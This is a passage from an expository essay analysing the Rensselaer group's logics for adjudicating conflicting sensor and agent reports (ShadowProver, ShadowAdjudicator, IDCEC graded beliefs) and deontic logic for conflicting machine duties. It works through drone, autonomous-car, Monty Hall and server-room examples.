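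The error in the definition is easy to make in a first-order language, because no formula of pure first-order logic can express "more agents believe φ than ψ" for groups of any size. A corrected definition could spell out the possible cases for a fixed list of agents, or use a logic with arithmetic to count the agents who hold each belief. ShadowProver should be able to run a corrected version, since Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that users can add inference schemata to it in a special-purpose language.

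### What the software did

Bringsjord and colleagues simulated the adjudicator's reasoning about each agent in a separate run of ShadowProver. In the order of the reports, the runs took 3.52, 3.82, 2.88 and 2.87 seconds, about 13 seconds in total. These times cover steps such as getting from "the drone believes that nobody is inside" to "the drone believes that ρ2 fails". The researchers list no run that compares the agents or assigns a level. If they assigned the levels by hand, the software could not have shown that the definition gives different levels from theirs.

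Their general method for making an ethical machine has four steps: choose an ethical theory, automate proofs about what it requires, build this reasoning into a robot's operating system, and install the system in a physical robot. For the hospital scenario, they count only the first step as complete. They implemented part of the reasoning and left "more robust implementations" to future work.

Bringsjord and colleagues describe the third step as incomplete but expect it to need no new research. Engineers could add safeguards on top of the operating system to restrict obviously dangerous abilities, which is quick but leaves room for unethical behaviour that nobody foresaw. Or they could require all of the robot's code to comply with an ethical layer inside the operating system, which Bringsjord and colleagues consider the only way to guarantee that the chosen ethical code stays in force. They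 call the fourth step partially finished. But the scenario's reports were formulas entered into a prover, and they admit that they "took liberties" in assuming the machines could perceive so much.

### What a broken drone believes

One of Bringsjord and colleagues' requirements for a reasoner is that it resolve inconsistencies when it can and otherwise tolerate them without having to stop. The faulty drone puts this to the test, because its belief is a contradiction:

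B(ldrone₁, t1, ∃p (Inside(p, building) ∧ ¬Inside(p, building)))

Anything follows from a contradiction, so the belief schema of μC implies that, a moment after its scan, the drone believes both that ρ2 fails and that ρ2 holds, whereas withholding would mean believing neither. Bringsjord and colleagues write that the adjudicator derives the withholding "using background information", but it could also use the belief schema to derive that the drone believes everything.

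The exact times only partly avoid this problem. The schema produces only beliefs that are later than their premises, so the drone could withhold belief at t1 and believe everything afterwards. But the definition of reasonableness compares all the agents at a single time, and when the adjudicator compares them at t2, the drone believes both sides and counts once for each.

These extra votes change the levels. After the second report, two agents believe that ρ2 fails, one believes that it holds, and none withholds. A strict head count in the 2017 order now gives level 3 instead of 2. The radar's report makes the count two against two, so the level drops to 1, as in the published table. The count and level stay there after the repaired drone's report, which should break the tie and raise the level to 3. The belief schema carries old beliefs forward and the patch does not delete them, so the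 drone believes both that ρ2 holds and that it fails.

That calculation treats the drone as the same agent before and after the patch, as does the published table, which gives it a single column. But the scenario's list of agents has separate entries for the faulty and the fixed drone. Counting them as two agents would change the strength of the adjudicator's final belief, because three agents would then believe that ρ2 fails and two that it holds, which restores level 3.

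The graded calculus in the paper's appendix offers a remedy, because its belief schema applies only if no contradiction follows from the premises. The drone's contradictory belief can never meet this condition, so the drone cannot use it as a premise. Neither "ρ2 fails" nor "ρ2 holds" follows from it, and the drone no longer votes for both. The contradiction also cannot carry forward to a later time, which is desirable after a repair.

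The condition still doesn't establish that the drone withholds judgment about ρ2. It prevents the adjudicator from proving that the drone has a belief about ρ2, but withholding requires that the drone have no such belief. The adjudicator needs another rule to infer that the belief is absent from the fact that it can't be proved, perhaps that an agent whose report about the building contradicts itself withholds judgment about ρ2. Somebody has to write that rule, and it may be what Bringsjord and colleagues mean by background information.

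The protection also depends on how the drone stores its error. Suppose it stores "this person is inside" and "this person is not inside" as two separate beliefs. Each is consistent on its own, so the drone may reason from either one, though not from both together. Suppose it also believes that attackers are in the building and that this person is the only civilian nearby. It can then infer from the first belief that ρ2 fails and from the second that ρ2 holds. The drone no longer believes everything, but it still votes for both sides. An engineer would do better to have the adjudicator detect the conflict and set aside whatever the drone infers from either belief until someone resolves the conflict.

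### A vote for an empty building

The high-altitude drone's belief that ρ2 fails is consistent, but it depends entirely on the belief that nobody is inside. Both working sensors that report later find people there. The drone may have missed them, or the men may have come in afterwards, since the faulty drone did scan somebody walking through a doorway. In either case, the high-altitude drone's report gives the squad no reason to think that ρ2 fails now. But the formula Inside(p, building) doesn't include a time, so the belief schema carries the old belief forward and the adjudicator still counts it.

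Without this vote, the final count is one against one. The adjudicator's belief that ρ2 fails and the opposite belief both have level 1, and neither side has a majority, just as after the third report. The published level of 3 therefore depends on a claim that both of the other working agents reject.

It helps to set out what the three working agents believe about each part of the question. (The repaired drone's formal report mentions only that a civilian is inside, but in the story it identifies both men as civilians.)

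| | Is anyone inside? | Are there attackers inside? | Are there civilians inside? | Does ρ2 hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | No | No | No | No |
| Radar | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repaired low-altitude drone | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No | No |

If the adjudicator counts each column, it gets a level 3 belief in every answer in the bottom row. It would believe that somebody is in the building, but that no attackers or civilians are there. None of the three agents believes this combination. The judges who voted on the breach of contract had the same problem.

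In this scenario the error does not harm the men inside. The squad may destroy the building only if ρ2 holds, and only the radar ever supports that. After the last report, a strict head count in the 2017 order assigns only level 1 to the belief that ρ2 holds, with or without the high-altitude drone. If the squad follows the group's older rule that a robot must prove an action permissible before performing it, the squad will not destroy the building even when the reports are tied.

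A small change to the scenario makes the error lethal. Suppose the squad already knows that the building contains a large store of weapons, so destroying it is worthwhile as long as no civilians are inside. The disputed clause is now "there are no civilians inside". The high-altitude drone accepts this clause because it believes the building is empty, and the radar accepts it because it believes the men are attackers. The repaired drone rejects it because it has seen two civilians through the window. Since the clause is accepted two to one, the adjudicator believes it at level 3, and the squad destroys the building with both men inside.

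The two agents in that majority have incompatible reasons for concluding that there are no civilians. The radar reports people inside, and the high-altitude drone contradicts this. At most one of their arguments can be sound, yet both votes count in full.

The adjudicator can settle the question more reliably by comparing the agents' reasons. The radar agent detected what looked like a weapon and inferred that the men were planning an attack, and therefore that they were not civilians. The repaired drone had a closer view and saw that the object was a car engine, so the radar agent's inferences no longer have a basis. Nothing in the radar agent's report casts similar doubt on what the drone saw. The adjudicator therefore has a good reason to believe the drone, even when it is outnumbered.

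Bringsjord and colleagues seem to think that their adjudicator reasons this way. When they discuss impossibility theorems about voting, they write that the adjudicator may disregard one agent's assertion if another agent has "an argument of higher likelihood". They add that their scenario contains precisely this sort of situation, and it does. But the definitions of the levels mention only which agents believe, disbelieve or withhold, so the car engine affects the result only by changing one drone's vote. Their informal summary begins with the words "everything else being equal", a condition that a radar and a drone at the window don't meet.

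### Looking inside the reports

Counting supporters can't settle a dispute between two witnesses who disagree. Bringsjord and colleagues begin their 2024 paper with such a case. Alice perceives a blue cube on a table, while Bob, looking at the same table through his glasses, insists it is an orange sphere. They argue that deductive logic alone can't adjudicate the dispute, however much information one adds. The 2021 levels can't either, since each description has one supporter and is therefore at level 1. Asking more people would break the tie, but might favour the wrong description if they all wore Bob's glasses. Knowing how the glasses affect colours and shapes, or how the room is lit, would be more useful.

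An adjudicator can improve on a head count by breaking each report into separate claims before combining them. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, 2026) takes a similar approach to a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The system extracts the content of the comments with a neural network and passes it to a solver as soft constraints, which the solver can violate if it has to. The solver looks for the result most consistent with the conflicting testimony. Its verdicts differed from popularity-based labels 62% of the time and agreed with those of independent human evaluators 86% of the time.

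The same idea would partly fix the hospital verdict. The final reports contain seven claims: one from the high-altitude drone (nobody is inside), three from the radar (somebody is inside, there are attackers, there are no civilians) and three from the repaired drone (somebody is inside, there are civilians, there are no attackers). If the building is empty, four of these claims are false. If civilians, attackers or both are inside, exactly three are false. A solver that gives every claim equal weight would therefore reject the conclusion that the building is empty, which the head count fails to do. But it would have no basis for choosing between civilians and attackers, because it would have no information about the engine or the window.

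Bringsjord and colleagues submitted the 2021 paper in May 2020, so its method predates publication by some time. The RAIR Lab publication list (2022) shows the group had a second reasoner, ShadowAdjudicator, by September 2020, and returned to the subject in 2022 with a framework for "testimony-infused" adjudication. Giancola (2023), in *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents*, describes the algorithm behind ShadowAdjudicator and the graded logic it uses. In that logic, the strength of a conclusion depends on the premises used to derive it, regardless of how many agents share the conclusion.

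## How can arguments be weighed instead of counted?

An adjudicator has more reason to believe one eyewitness than ten people repeating a rumour. The Rensselaer group's later system tries to capture this by grading each argument according to its premises and accepting the strongest. It uses the inductive deontic cognitive event calculus (IDCEC), which adds graded beliefs to DCEC. A program called ShadowAdjudicator constructs and compares the arguments.

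### Eleven grades of likelihood

Giancola gives the example of a driver at a crossroads whose light has just turned green, while a car on the left is speeding up toward a light that has just turned red. People in this position think it highly likely that the other car will drive through, so they wait. They don't calculate a probability, though one could be computed from records of everyone who ever sped up toward a red light. IDCEC gives machines grades of likelihood of this kind, called cognitive likelihoods. B⁴(a, t, φ) means that agent a believes φ at time t with likelihood 4.

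| Value | Meaning | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Certain | −5 | Certainly not |
| 4 | Evident | −4 | Evidently not |
| 3 | Overwhelmingly likely (beyond reasonable doubt) | −3 | Overwhelmingly unlikely (beyond reasonable belief) |
| 2 | Likely | −2 | Unlikely |
| 1 | More likely than not | −1 | More unlikely than not |
| 0 | Counterbalanced | | |

The zero fills a gap in the 2017 grades, which had no value for an agent with no reason to lean either way. The group used 13 values in 2020 and 2022, with "very likely" between "likely" and "overwhelmingly likely", and cut them to 11 in 2024 without explaining why. The cut could change a verdict. An argument graded "very likely" used to beat one graded "likely", but the two tie if both now count as "likely".

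Bringsjord and colleagues stress in their 2024 paper that these values are not probabilities. They reserve certainty for mathematical statements, and they hold that even a theorem of logic may not be certain, because people have never heard of most theorems and so can't believe them. But IDCEC agents, like those of DCEC, believe whatever follows from their beliefs, and a theorem follows from any belief. An agent with a single consistent belief at 5 therefore believes every theorem at 5.

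They also state that if φ has likelihood 5, its negation has likelihood 0. The table suggests that the negation should instead have likelihood −5, and one of their own case studies assumes this by treating belief in not-φ at some value as belief in φ at the corresponding negative value.

### How a belief gets its grade

The 2024 paper sets out four rules for graded beliefs and leaves the rest to Giancola's dissertation:

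- **Hearsay.** If someone tells an agent that φ, the agent later believes φ at 1.
- **Perception.** If an agent perceives φ, it believes φ at 4. The value isn't 5 because perception can mislead.
- **Persistence.** An agent keeps a belief at the same value unless one can prove that it no longer holds the belief at that value.
- **Weakest link.** If an agent's beliefs are consistent with one another and together prove φ, the agent believes φ at the lowest of their values.

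Suppose the machine that controls the fire-suppression gas detects a warm shape in the server room on camera, so it believes with strength 4 that the shape is there. If a technician has told it that any such shape is a person, it believes that rule with strength 1, and so believes with strength 1 that a person is inside. If its designers entered the rule with strength 3, the conclusion has strength 3. The camera's reading is equally strong in both cases, but the conclusion takes the rule's strength because the rule is weaker than the reading.

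Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, defends the weakest-link rule with the example of an engineer who calculates the size of a bridge girder from a hundred measurements. If each measurement has an independent 0.99 probability of being right, the probability that all are right is only about 0.37. Engineers rely on such calculations anyway, as Pollock says, though they also build in safety margins.

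The persistence rule is harder to defend because it never lets a belief weaken with age. If the machine sees a warning lamp glow red at noon and green at one o'clock, it will believe both colours at four o'clock, because it cannot use the four rules to prove that it has dropped the earlier belief. Pollock avoids this by letting old observations lose strength. If a condition has probability ρ of lasting from one moment to the next, it has probability ρⁿ of lasting n moments. At one o'clock, the noon observation is then a weaker reason than the new one, so the machine can conclude that the lamp has changed.

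### How ShadowAdjudicator compares arguments

Caminada and Amgoud divide argumentation into four steps, as listed in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026): construct arguments for and against a statement, find the conflicts among them, evaluate which arguments are acceptable, and derive conclusions. ShadowAdjudicator relies on ShadowProver for much of the first step. According to Giancola and Bringsjord's lecture slides *Reasoning with Inconsistency* (2020), ShadowProver supplies the ungraded sub-proofs, and an added algorithm with its own inference schemata turns them into graded arguments.

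Under the weakest-link rule, the program reasons inside an agent's beliefs as ShadowProver does, but it also has to check that the beliefs don't prove a contradiction and give the conclusion the lowest of their values. If the check reaches its time limit, the beliefs could still prove a contradiction that it hasn't found.

If this produces arguments for both φ and not-φ, the one with the higher likelihood wins. Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2022), in *Novel Intensional Defeasible Reasoning for AI*, illustrate this with the Nixon diamond, a standard puzzle about defeasible reasoning. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both. Using the older 13-value scale, they assign these values:

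| | Pacifist | Not a pacifist |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Quakers are pacifists (4) | Republicans are not pacifists (3) |
| Fact about Nixon | He was a Quaker (1) | He was a Republican (5) |
| Conclusion | He was a pacifist (1) | He was not a pacifist (3) |

The agent concludes that Nixon was not a pacifist. Giancola and colleagues argue that his Quaker parents make it at best likely that he was a Quaker, while his party registration makes it evident that he was a Republican. Someone who rated "he was a Quaker" at 4 would get the opposite verdict from the same rules. They acknowledge this and say the particular result isn't the point. The method adds a record of where the disagreement lies, so two people who reach different verdicts can see that they differ over Nixon's religion and argue about that.

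### A car that kept forgetting

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a four-lane road. She was the first pedestrian killed by an autonomous car. In *Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI*, Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues (2020) ask whether adjudication could have saved her.

The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when its radar detected her, about 5.6 seconds before the collision. Less than half a second later, the lidar (a laser sensor) detected her too, but the system classified her as "other" and not moving. It then switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other", later used "bicycle" and "unknown", and discarded its record of her movement each time the label changed. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around her, and 0.3 seconds later it found that this was impossible. It began braking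 0.2 seconds before impact.

Giancola and colleagues propose a car with several reasoners, some of which may draw on neural networks, and an adjudicator that compares their arguments. One reasoner follows the logic of the actual car. It believes with strength 1 that the pedestrian is stationary and that the car therefore doesn't need to brake. Another keeps a record of her earlier positions, however she is classified. It believes with strength 2 that she is moving and hasn't seen the car, and that the car therefore needs to brake. The adjudicator chooses the stronger argument, so the car brakes.

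ShadowProver produced simplified versions of the two arguments in 0.35 and 0.32 seconds. Giancola and colleagues calculate that the car would have had about 4.85 seconds left to avoid her. They had not yet implemented a reasoner that could produce the full arguments, so these times show that the logic could be fast enough but don't establish that a working car would have stopped.

The verdict depends on the difference between 2 and 1. Giancola and colleagues justify this difference in a footnote by noting that the second reasoner relies on several observations and the first on single ones. That is a sensible reason, but none of the four rules of 2024 depends on the number of observations. They give every perceived belief a value of 4, so "she is stationary" and "she is moving" would both have value 4. The argument for braking also requires the belief that she hasn't seen the car, which is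 hard to perceive directly. If that belief has a lower value, the argument for braking loses.

Adjudication may not have been necessary either. The second reasoner is right because it keeps the pedestrian's track when her label changes. A car fixed to do the same would have had good reason to brake without weighing the opposing argument. An adjudicator would be more useful where neither reasoner has such an obvious fault.

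Comparing likelihoods also leaves out how much harm each action could do. A car should usually brake for a pedestrian even if it believes, at 1 or 2, that it won't hit her, because an unnecessary stop does far less harm than hitting her. The stronger argument determines what the car should believe about the collision, but the car also needs to compare the harms to decide whether to brake.

### Whether to switch doors

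The Monty Hall problem has a known answer, so it is a better check on the reasoning. A game show hides a million dollars behind one of three doors and a donkey behind each of the others. The contestant picks Door 1. The host, who knows where the money is, opens Door 3 to reveal a donkey and offers to let the contestant switch to Door 2.

The correct argument covers the three places the money could be. Staying wins only if the money is behind Door 1, so staying has a 1/3 chance. If the money is behind Door 2, the host must open Door 3, and if it is behind Door 3, he must open Door 2. Switching wins in both cases, so it has a 2/3 chance. The usual argument for staying is that two closed doors remain, so each has a 1/2 chance and there is no reason to switch.

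In the 2024 study, ShadowAdjudicator looked for proofs of winning in all six combinations of policy and location. It found proofs for the three winning combinations and correctly found none for the other three. Bringsjord and colleagues give the belief that one should switch a value of 4 rather than 5, because the argument relies on perceiving the game correctly. This value applies to the claim that switching is the better policy; the chance of winning by switching is still 2/3. The argument for staying gets 1 because its key step, that each remaining door has a 1/2 chance, is supported only by hearsay, which has a value of 1.

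Most people answer that the contestant should stay, and many mathematicians once insisted on it, so a majority vote would favor staying. Under the hearsay rule, a thousand people who say "stay" produce the same value as one person who says it, so they cannot outweigh the proof.

But the argument for staying loses only because somebody has classified its key step as hearsay, and its defenders can offer better support. Bringsjord and colleagues describe one attempt, an analogy with a horse race. You bet on one of three evenly matched horses, and another goes lame during the race. Your horse and the remaining one now each have a 1/2 chance of winning, so changing your bet is pointless, and the same supposedly holds for the doors. An agent that accepted this analogy at 4 would have equally strong arguments for switching and staying.

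The analogy fails because the host knows where the money is and avoids that door, whereas a horse goes lame regardless of your bet. Bringsjord and colleagues explain this difference. Their explanation gives an adjudicator a reason to lower the value of the analogy, but the four rules would not have produced that reason.

### A device behind a dust cloud

The third application reworks the hospital scenario. Several people in a building are working on an unknown device, in an area with a history of terrorist training. A high-altitude drone, a low-altitude drone and a ground robot with wall-penetrating radar report to an adjudicator, which must judge whether there is a threat. Bringsjord and colleagues ran the scenario in Minigrid, a simulated world of square tiles. The drones and the robot used ARCADIA, a program that models human attention, so each reported an object only after attending to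 it long enough to represent it fully.

| Step | What happens | Belief that there is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The high drone sees only the building | 0, counterbalanced |
| 2 | A dust cloud blocks the low drone's view | 0, counterbalanced |
| 3 | The radar detects two men around the device | 1, more likely than not |
| 4 | The dust clears and the low drone sees a car engine | −2, unlikely |

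The first step improves on the hospital scenario, where the high drone's failure to see anyone counted as a vote against destroying the building. In this step, a scout that perceives neither a threat nor its absence has a belief of 0, which supports neither side.

The adjudicator combines the scouts' beliefs with a rule written for this mission. If h, r and l are the values that the high drone, the radar and the low drone assign to a statement, the adjudicator believes the statement at:

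max(h/4, r/4, l/2)

At step 3 the radar perceives a threat, so r is 4 and the others are 0. The maximum is 1, as in the table. (One premise printed for this step has the radar perceiving that there is *no* threat, which would give −1. This must be a misprint.)

In step 4, the low drone perceives no threat, so for the statement "there is a threat", l is −4 and r is still 4. The formula gives max(0, 1, −2) = 1. For "there is no threat", the signs are reversed, and the formula gives max(0, −1, 2) = 2. The argument against a threat therefore wins, 2 to 1, and the adjudicator believes "no threat" at 2, which is the same as believing "threat" at −2.

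So the verdict depends on dividing the low drone's value by 2 and the radar's by 4. Bringsjord and colleagues say that some sensors are more powerful than others, which is reasonable, but they don't explain why they chose these numbers. Under the ordinary hearsay rule, both reports would have value 1 and the adjudicator could not choose between them. If an engineer had rated the radar above the drone's camera and swapped the divisors, the adjudicator would conclude that a threat is likely, although the camera plainly showed a car engine.

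The arithmetic is doubtful. Bringsjord and colleagues describe the likelihoods as 11 separate values, each with its own justification, not as numbers on a continuous scale. But the mission rule divides them, so a radar belief at 3 would become 0.75, which isn't one of the 11.

Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeater (a reason that defeats an argument) offers a more direct way to handle the engine. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater attacks the connection between a reason and its conclusion. For example, if something looks red but you learn that it is under red light, you lose your reason for thinking it red, but you gain no reason for thinking it isn't. The engine is both kinds of defeater because it suggests that the men are harmless and removes the basis for interpreting the radar image as a bomb. The mission rule needs the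 divisors because it uses only the first effect.

The same paper reports what happens when a robot simply loses information. The group's robot, PERI.2, had to place nine coloured shapes on a grid using visual clues. With all the clues in view, it proved where the blue square belonged and put it there. When artificial fog hid three clues, it could no longer find a proof, so it had no justified move.

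### One strong argument against three weak ones

Suppose the machine in the server room sees a person inside on its own camera. A guard, a cleaner and a manager then each tell it the room is empty. The camera evidence for "occupied" has a weight of 4, and each report for "empty" has a weight of 1. The machine doesn't add the reports' weights together, so 4 beats 1 and it keeps the gas off. It would do the same if thirty people said the room was empty.

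Pollock also denies that a conclusion gains strength from having several separate arguments, which is why his reasoner treats joint testimony as an argument of its own. He points out that two witnesses can be better or worse evidence than one, depending on the community. In some communities people speak independently, while in others they might confirm each other's stories only when the stories are made up.

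He differs from the Rensselaer group about what a losing argument does. In his 2001 system it still weakens the winner, and the machine subtracts one strength from the other. An undercutting and a rebutting defeater can also work together to defeat an argument that neither could defeat alone. His strengths are real numbers, so applying his subtraction to the 11 values is only an illustration:

| Evidence against the camera's report (4) | Highest value wins | Pollock's subtraction |
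|---|---|---|
| One person says "empty" (1) | Occupied, at 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Three people say "empty" (1 each) | Occupied, at 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| An argument for "empty" at 3 | Occupied, at 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| An argument for "empty" at 2, and an argument at 2 that a hot cabinet is fooling the camera | Occupied, at 4 | 4 − (2 + 2) = 0 |

The last two rows favour Pollock, because a machine should be less confident when it has a nearly equal argument for the other side than when it has none.

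Whether the three people should count for more than one depends on where they got their information. Suppose the camera is right nine times out of ten, each person is right seven times out of ten, and the room is equally likely to be occupied or empty before any reports. If all four sources are independent, the odds that someone is inside are 9 × (3/7)³, or about 0.71 to 1 (a 41% probability). If all three people read the same door counter, their reports count as one, and the odds are 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1 (79%). The rule that the highest value wins suits the second case better. In the first, the three weaker reports together outweigh the camera, but a 41% chance of suffocating someone is still ample reason to keep the gas off.

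The group's motivating example for ShadowAdjudicator needs this kind of corroboration. Giancola and Bringsjord describe a cockpit where a faulty sensor feeds one pilot a wrong reading of the aircraft's pitch. A function meant to reduce clutter has disabled the one that normally compares the two pilots' displays. They want an automated reasoner to detect that the second pilot's display matches the backup instruments and send its data to both pilots. But if each instrument's reading counts as a perception, the wrong reading and the two that agree all have value 4, so choosing the higher value can't decide between them. The slides present a solution in Pollock's OSCAR rather than in ShadowAdjudicator.

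Other recent systems let several arguments contribute at once. *ARGORA* (2026) describes programs in which language models write arguments and place them in a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, a graph where arguments have numerical strengths and can support as well as attack one another. In most such frameworks, three weak arguments can together outweigh a strong one, so designers have to worry that three versions of one rumour will count as three arguments.

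### When the values are equal

The rule that the higher likelihood wins does not resolve ties. Pollock withholds judgment in such cases, because subtracting equal strengths leaves zero. IDCEC can naturally represent this result with its value 0. For example, Alice sees a blue cube, while Bob sees an orange sphere through his glasses. Their dispute is a tie because an adjudicator that hears both of them believes each description at likelihood 1.

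A value of 0 can also mean different things. In the threat study, it means that the scouts have seen nothing relevant. If two clear perceptions conflicted, it would mean that at least one sensor is probably broken. The machine should gather more evidence in the first case and call for a repair in the second, but it can't distinguish the two cases from the number alone.

The result can also depend on when the agent resolves a tie. Pollock imagines that Jones and Smith heard the same weather forecast, but Jones says it predicted rain and Smith says it didn't. You then hear a different forecast of no rain. If an IDCEC agent first resolves the tie between Jones and Smith by setting "the earlier forecast predicted rain" to 0, the argument for rain also gets 0, and the new forecast wins at 1. If the agent compares only the finished arguments, Jones's report supports rain at 1 and ties with the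 new forecast. Pollock leans toward believing that it won't rain, but specialists he asked at a workshop did not agree on such cases.

### Are fixed values justified?

With a fixed value for each source, an engineer needn't estimate hundreds of probabilities, and a user can understand "you only heard this from someone" as a reason for caution. Values of 1 for hearsay and 4 for perception seem sensible defaults when the machine knows nothing else about the source.

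These values are poor for sources the machine knows something about. An eyewitness, someone repeating a rumour and a known liar all yield 1. A sharp image, a smeared one and whatever Bob sees through his glasses all yield 4 if the machine counts them as perceptions. The threat study had to replace the hearsay rule with a mission rule for this reason. Some theorists doubt that reasons have measurable weights at all. *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) discusses the view of Trudy Govier, who accepts that some premises outweigh others but denies that one can literally measure their weight. Her view is compatible with an ordered scale but not with dividing the scale's values by 4.

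One could check the values by recording how often beliefs at each level turn out to be true. If beliefs at 4 from a certain camera were wrong more often than beliefs at 2 from the radar, the engineer would have to change the values. None of the three applications includes such a record or a comparison with a simpler method. In the threat study, the simpler rule "believe the low drone if it can see, and otherwise the radar" would give the same verdict at every step, except for the exact grade.

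The group hasn't compared the system with human judgment either. In 2022 Giancola and colleagues wrote that they could not call their approach cognitively adequate until experiments with people agreed with it. They discuss one possible experiment, based on the psychologist Ruth Byrne's suppression task. In that task, people are told that Mary will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It follows that she will study late. When Byrne added the premise that Mary will study late if the library stays open, most people no longer drew that conclusion, although it still follows.

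In the group's version, Mary's mother knows that Mary's father knows about the essay. Their ideal agent works through both layers of knowledge and concludes with certainty that Mary will study late. They expect most people to fail again. But people may reasonably take the added premise as a hint that the library could be closed, and so treat the first rule as defeasible. Giancola and colleagues also say that their calculus could model any experimental result. So an experiment could show which premises and values match people's reasoning, but it couldn't be evidence against the calculus itself.

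Agreement with people would not clearly count in an adjudicator's favor anyway. The 2024 paper, which appears to be the group's latest full account of IDCEC, also describes the Lying Machine, an earlier program by Micah Clark that constructs persuasive arguments whether or not they are valid. In his experiments, people found its misleading arguments credible even when they also saw valid rebuttals. An adjudicator that graded arguments as those people did would have advised the contestant to stay with Door 1.

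## What happens when the obligations themselves conflict?

An adjudicator may know every relevant fact and still be unable to fulfil both of its duties. Suppose the technician in the server room has no breathing apparatus and the fire is spreading toward the hospital ward. A ward monitor reports that the machine ought to release the gas to protect the patients, and a room monitor reports that it ought to withhold the gas to protect the technician. Nobody disputes the facts, and both reports could be true, so comparing the strength of the monitors' evidence won't settle what the machine should do.

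### How two duties break the standard logic

Write O(p) for "it ought to be that p". Standard deontic logic adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic, which Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, set out as follows:

- Axiom K: if O(if p then q) and O(p), then O(q).
- Axiom D: O(p) and O(not-p) are never both true.
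- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, then O(p).

Let R stand for "the machine releases the gas". The contradiction is immediate:

1. O(R) (the ward monitor's report).
2. O(not-R) (the room monitor's report).
3. Not both O(R) and O(not-R) (axiom D).
4. Contradiction (from lines 1, 2 and 3).

Dropping axiom D removes the contradiction but leaves a problem nearly as bad. Let M be any statement, such as "the machine locks the ward's doors".

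1. If R, then if not-R, then M (a theorem, because R and not-R together imply anything).
2. O(if R, then if not-R, then M) (by necessitation).
3. O(if not-R, then M) (from line 2 and O(R), by K).
4. O(M) (from line 3 and O(not-R), by K).

The logic is now consistent, but every action is obligatory, including locking the doors and leaving them open.

Standard deontic logic also fails when somebody neglects a duty. Roderick Chisholm, whose grades of belief the Rensselaer group borrowed, showed this with a puzzle about a man called Jones:

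1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

All four sentences could easily be true. But the first two imply, by K, that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and the last two imply that he ought not to. Axiom D again gives a contradiction. Rewriting the third sentence as "it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" avoids the contradiction, but the new sentence follows from the first one alone. "It ought to be that if he doesn't go, he burns their house down" also follows from the first, so the new sentence no longer gives Jones any guidance.

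Logicians call the third sentence a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when someone has violated another duty. Machines that work with people will need such obligations to cope when their human partners fail in their duties. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* quotes the Rensselaer group's 2006 article on this problem.

### Ranking the possible outcomes

One repair makes every obligation conditional. O(q/p) means "given p, it ought to be that q". System E, a logic developed by Lennart Åqvist, ranks possible situations from better to worse, and O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best situations where p holds. Jones's obligations then no longer conflict, because in the best situations he goes and tells his neighbours, and in the best of those where he stays at home, he doesn't tell them.

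The two monitors' rules become "given that the fire threatens the ward, release the gas" and "given that someone is in the room, don't release it". Both rules can be true at once. Of the situations where the fire threatens the ward, the best is one where the room is empty and the machine releases the gas. Of the situations where someone is in the room, the best is one where the ward is safe and the gas stays off.

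When a technician is inside and the ward is under threat, neither of those situations is possible. Either the technician dies and the ward is saved, or the technician lives and the ward burns. System E does not extend either rule to this case, so the answer depends on how people have ranked the two outcomes. If they rank them equally, the machine has no duty to choose one over the other.

The result is worse if people leave the two outcomes unranked. A situation counts as best in E only if it is at least as good as every alternative, and neither outcome is. There are then no best situations, so every q trivially holds in all of them. Given a technician inside and a threat to the ward, the machine therefore ought to release the gas, ought not to release it, and ought to lock the ward's doors. An engineer using E should check that the ranking covers the hard cases.

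### Ranking the duties

It may be easier to rank duties than whole situations. The philosopher W. D. Ross held in 1930 that many duties are only *prima facie*: they bind us unless something more important overrides them. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, trace defeasible reasoning to this idea and to H. L. A. Hart's work on contracts. Chisholm then brought defeasible reasoning from ethics into the theory of knowledge, where Pollock developed it. Horty has since brought the formal methods back to ethics, with a theory of reasons based on Reiter's default logic.

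In such a theory, each duty is a default rule, such as "if the fire threatens the ward, release the gas", and some defaults have priority over others. Both monitors' defaults apply here. If the room monitor's default has priority, it defeats the other, and the machine ought to keep the gas off. If the ward monitor's default has priority, the machine ought to release the gas.

If neither default has priority, the machine can follow either one but not both, which gives two consistent sets of conclusions. An engineer could count something as a duty if it appears in at least one set. The machine then has both duties but no duty to do the impossible, and the conflict doesn't make everything a duty, because the machine never combines conclusions from different sets. Or the engineer could count only what appears in both sets, which leaves the machine with no duty about the gas.

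Defaults can also express a kind of reason that a ranking of outcomes leaves out. Suppose the ward monitor's duty rests on an order from a manager who turns out to have no authority over the fire system. The manager's lack of authority removes a reason for releasing the gas without adding a reason against it. Prakken and Horty note that Pollock's undercutting defeaters closely resemble what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called exclusionary reasons, or reasons to disregard other reasons.

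Someone still has to supply the priorities. The project described on the website Machine Ethics starts from cases where people generally agree about the right action, identifies the duties involved, and derives a principle that balances them. People would presumably agree to keep the gas off if a technician were in the room and the ward were empty, and to release it if the room were empty and the ward full. Neither case puts the duties in conflict, so it is less clear what a principle derived from them should recommend when both the room and the ward are occupied.

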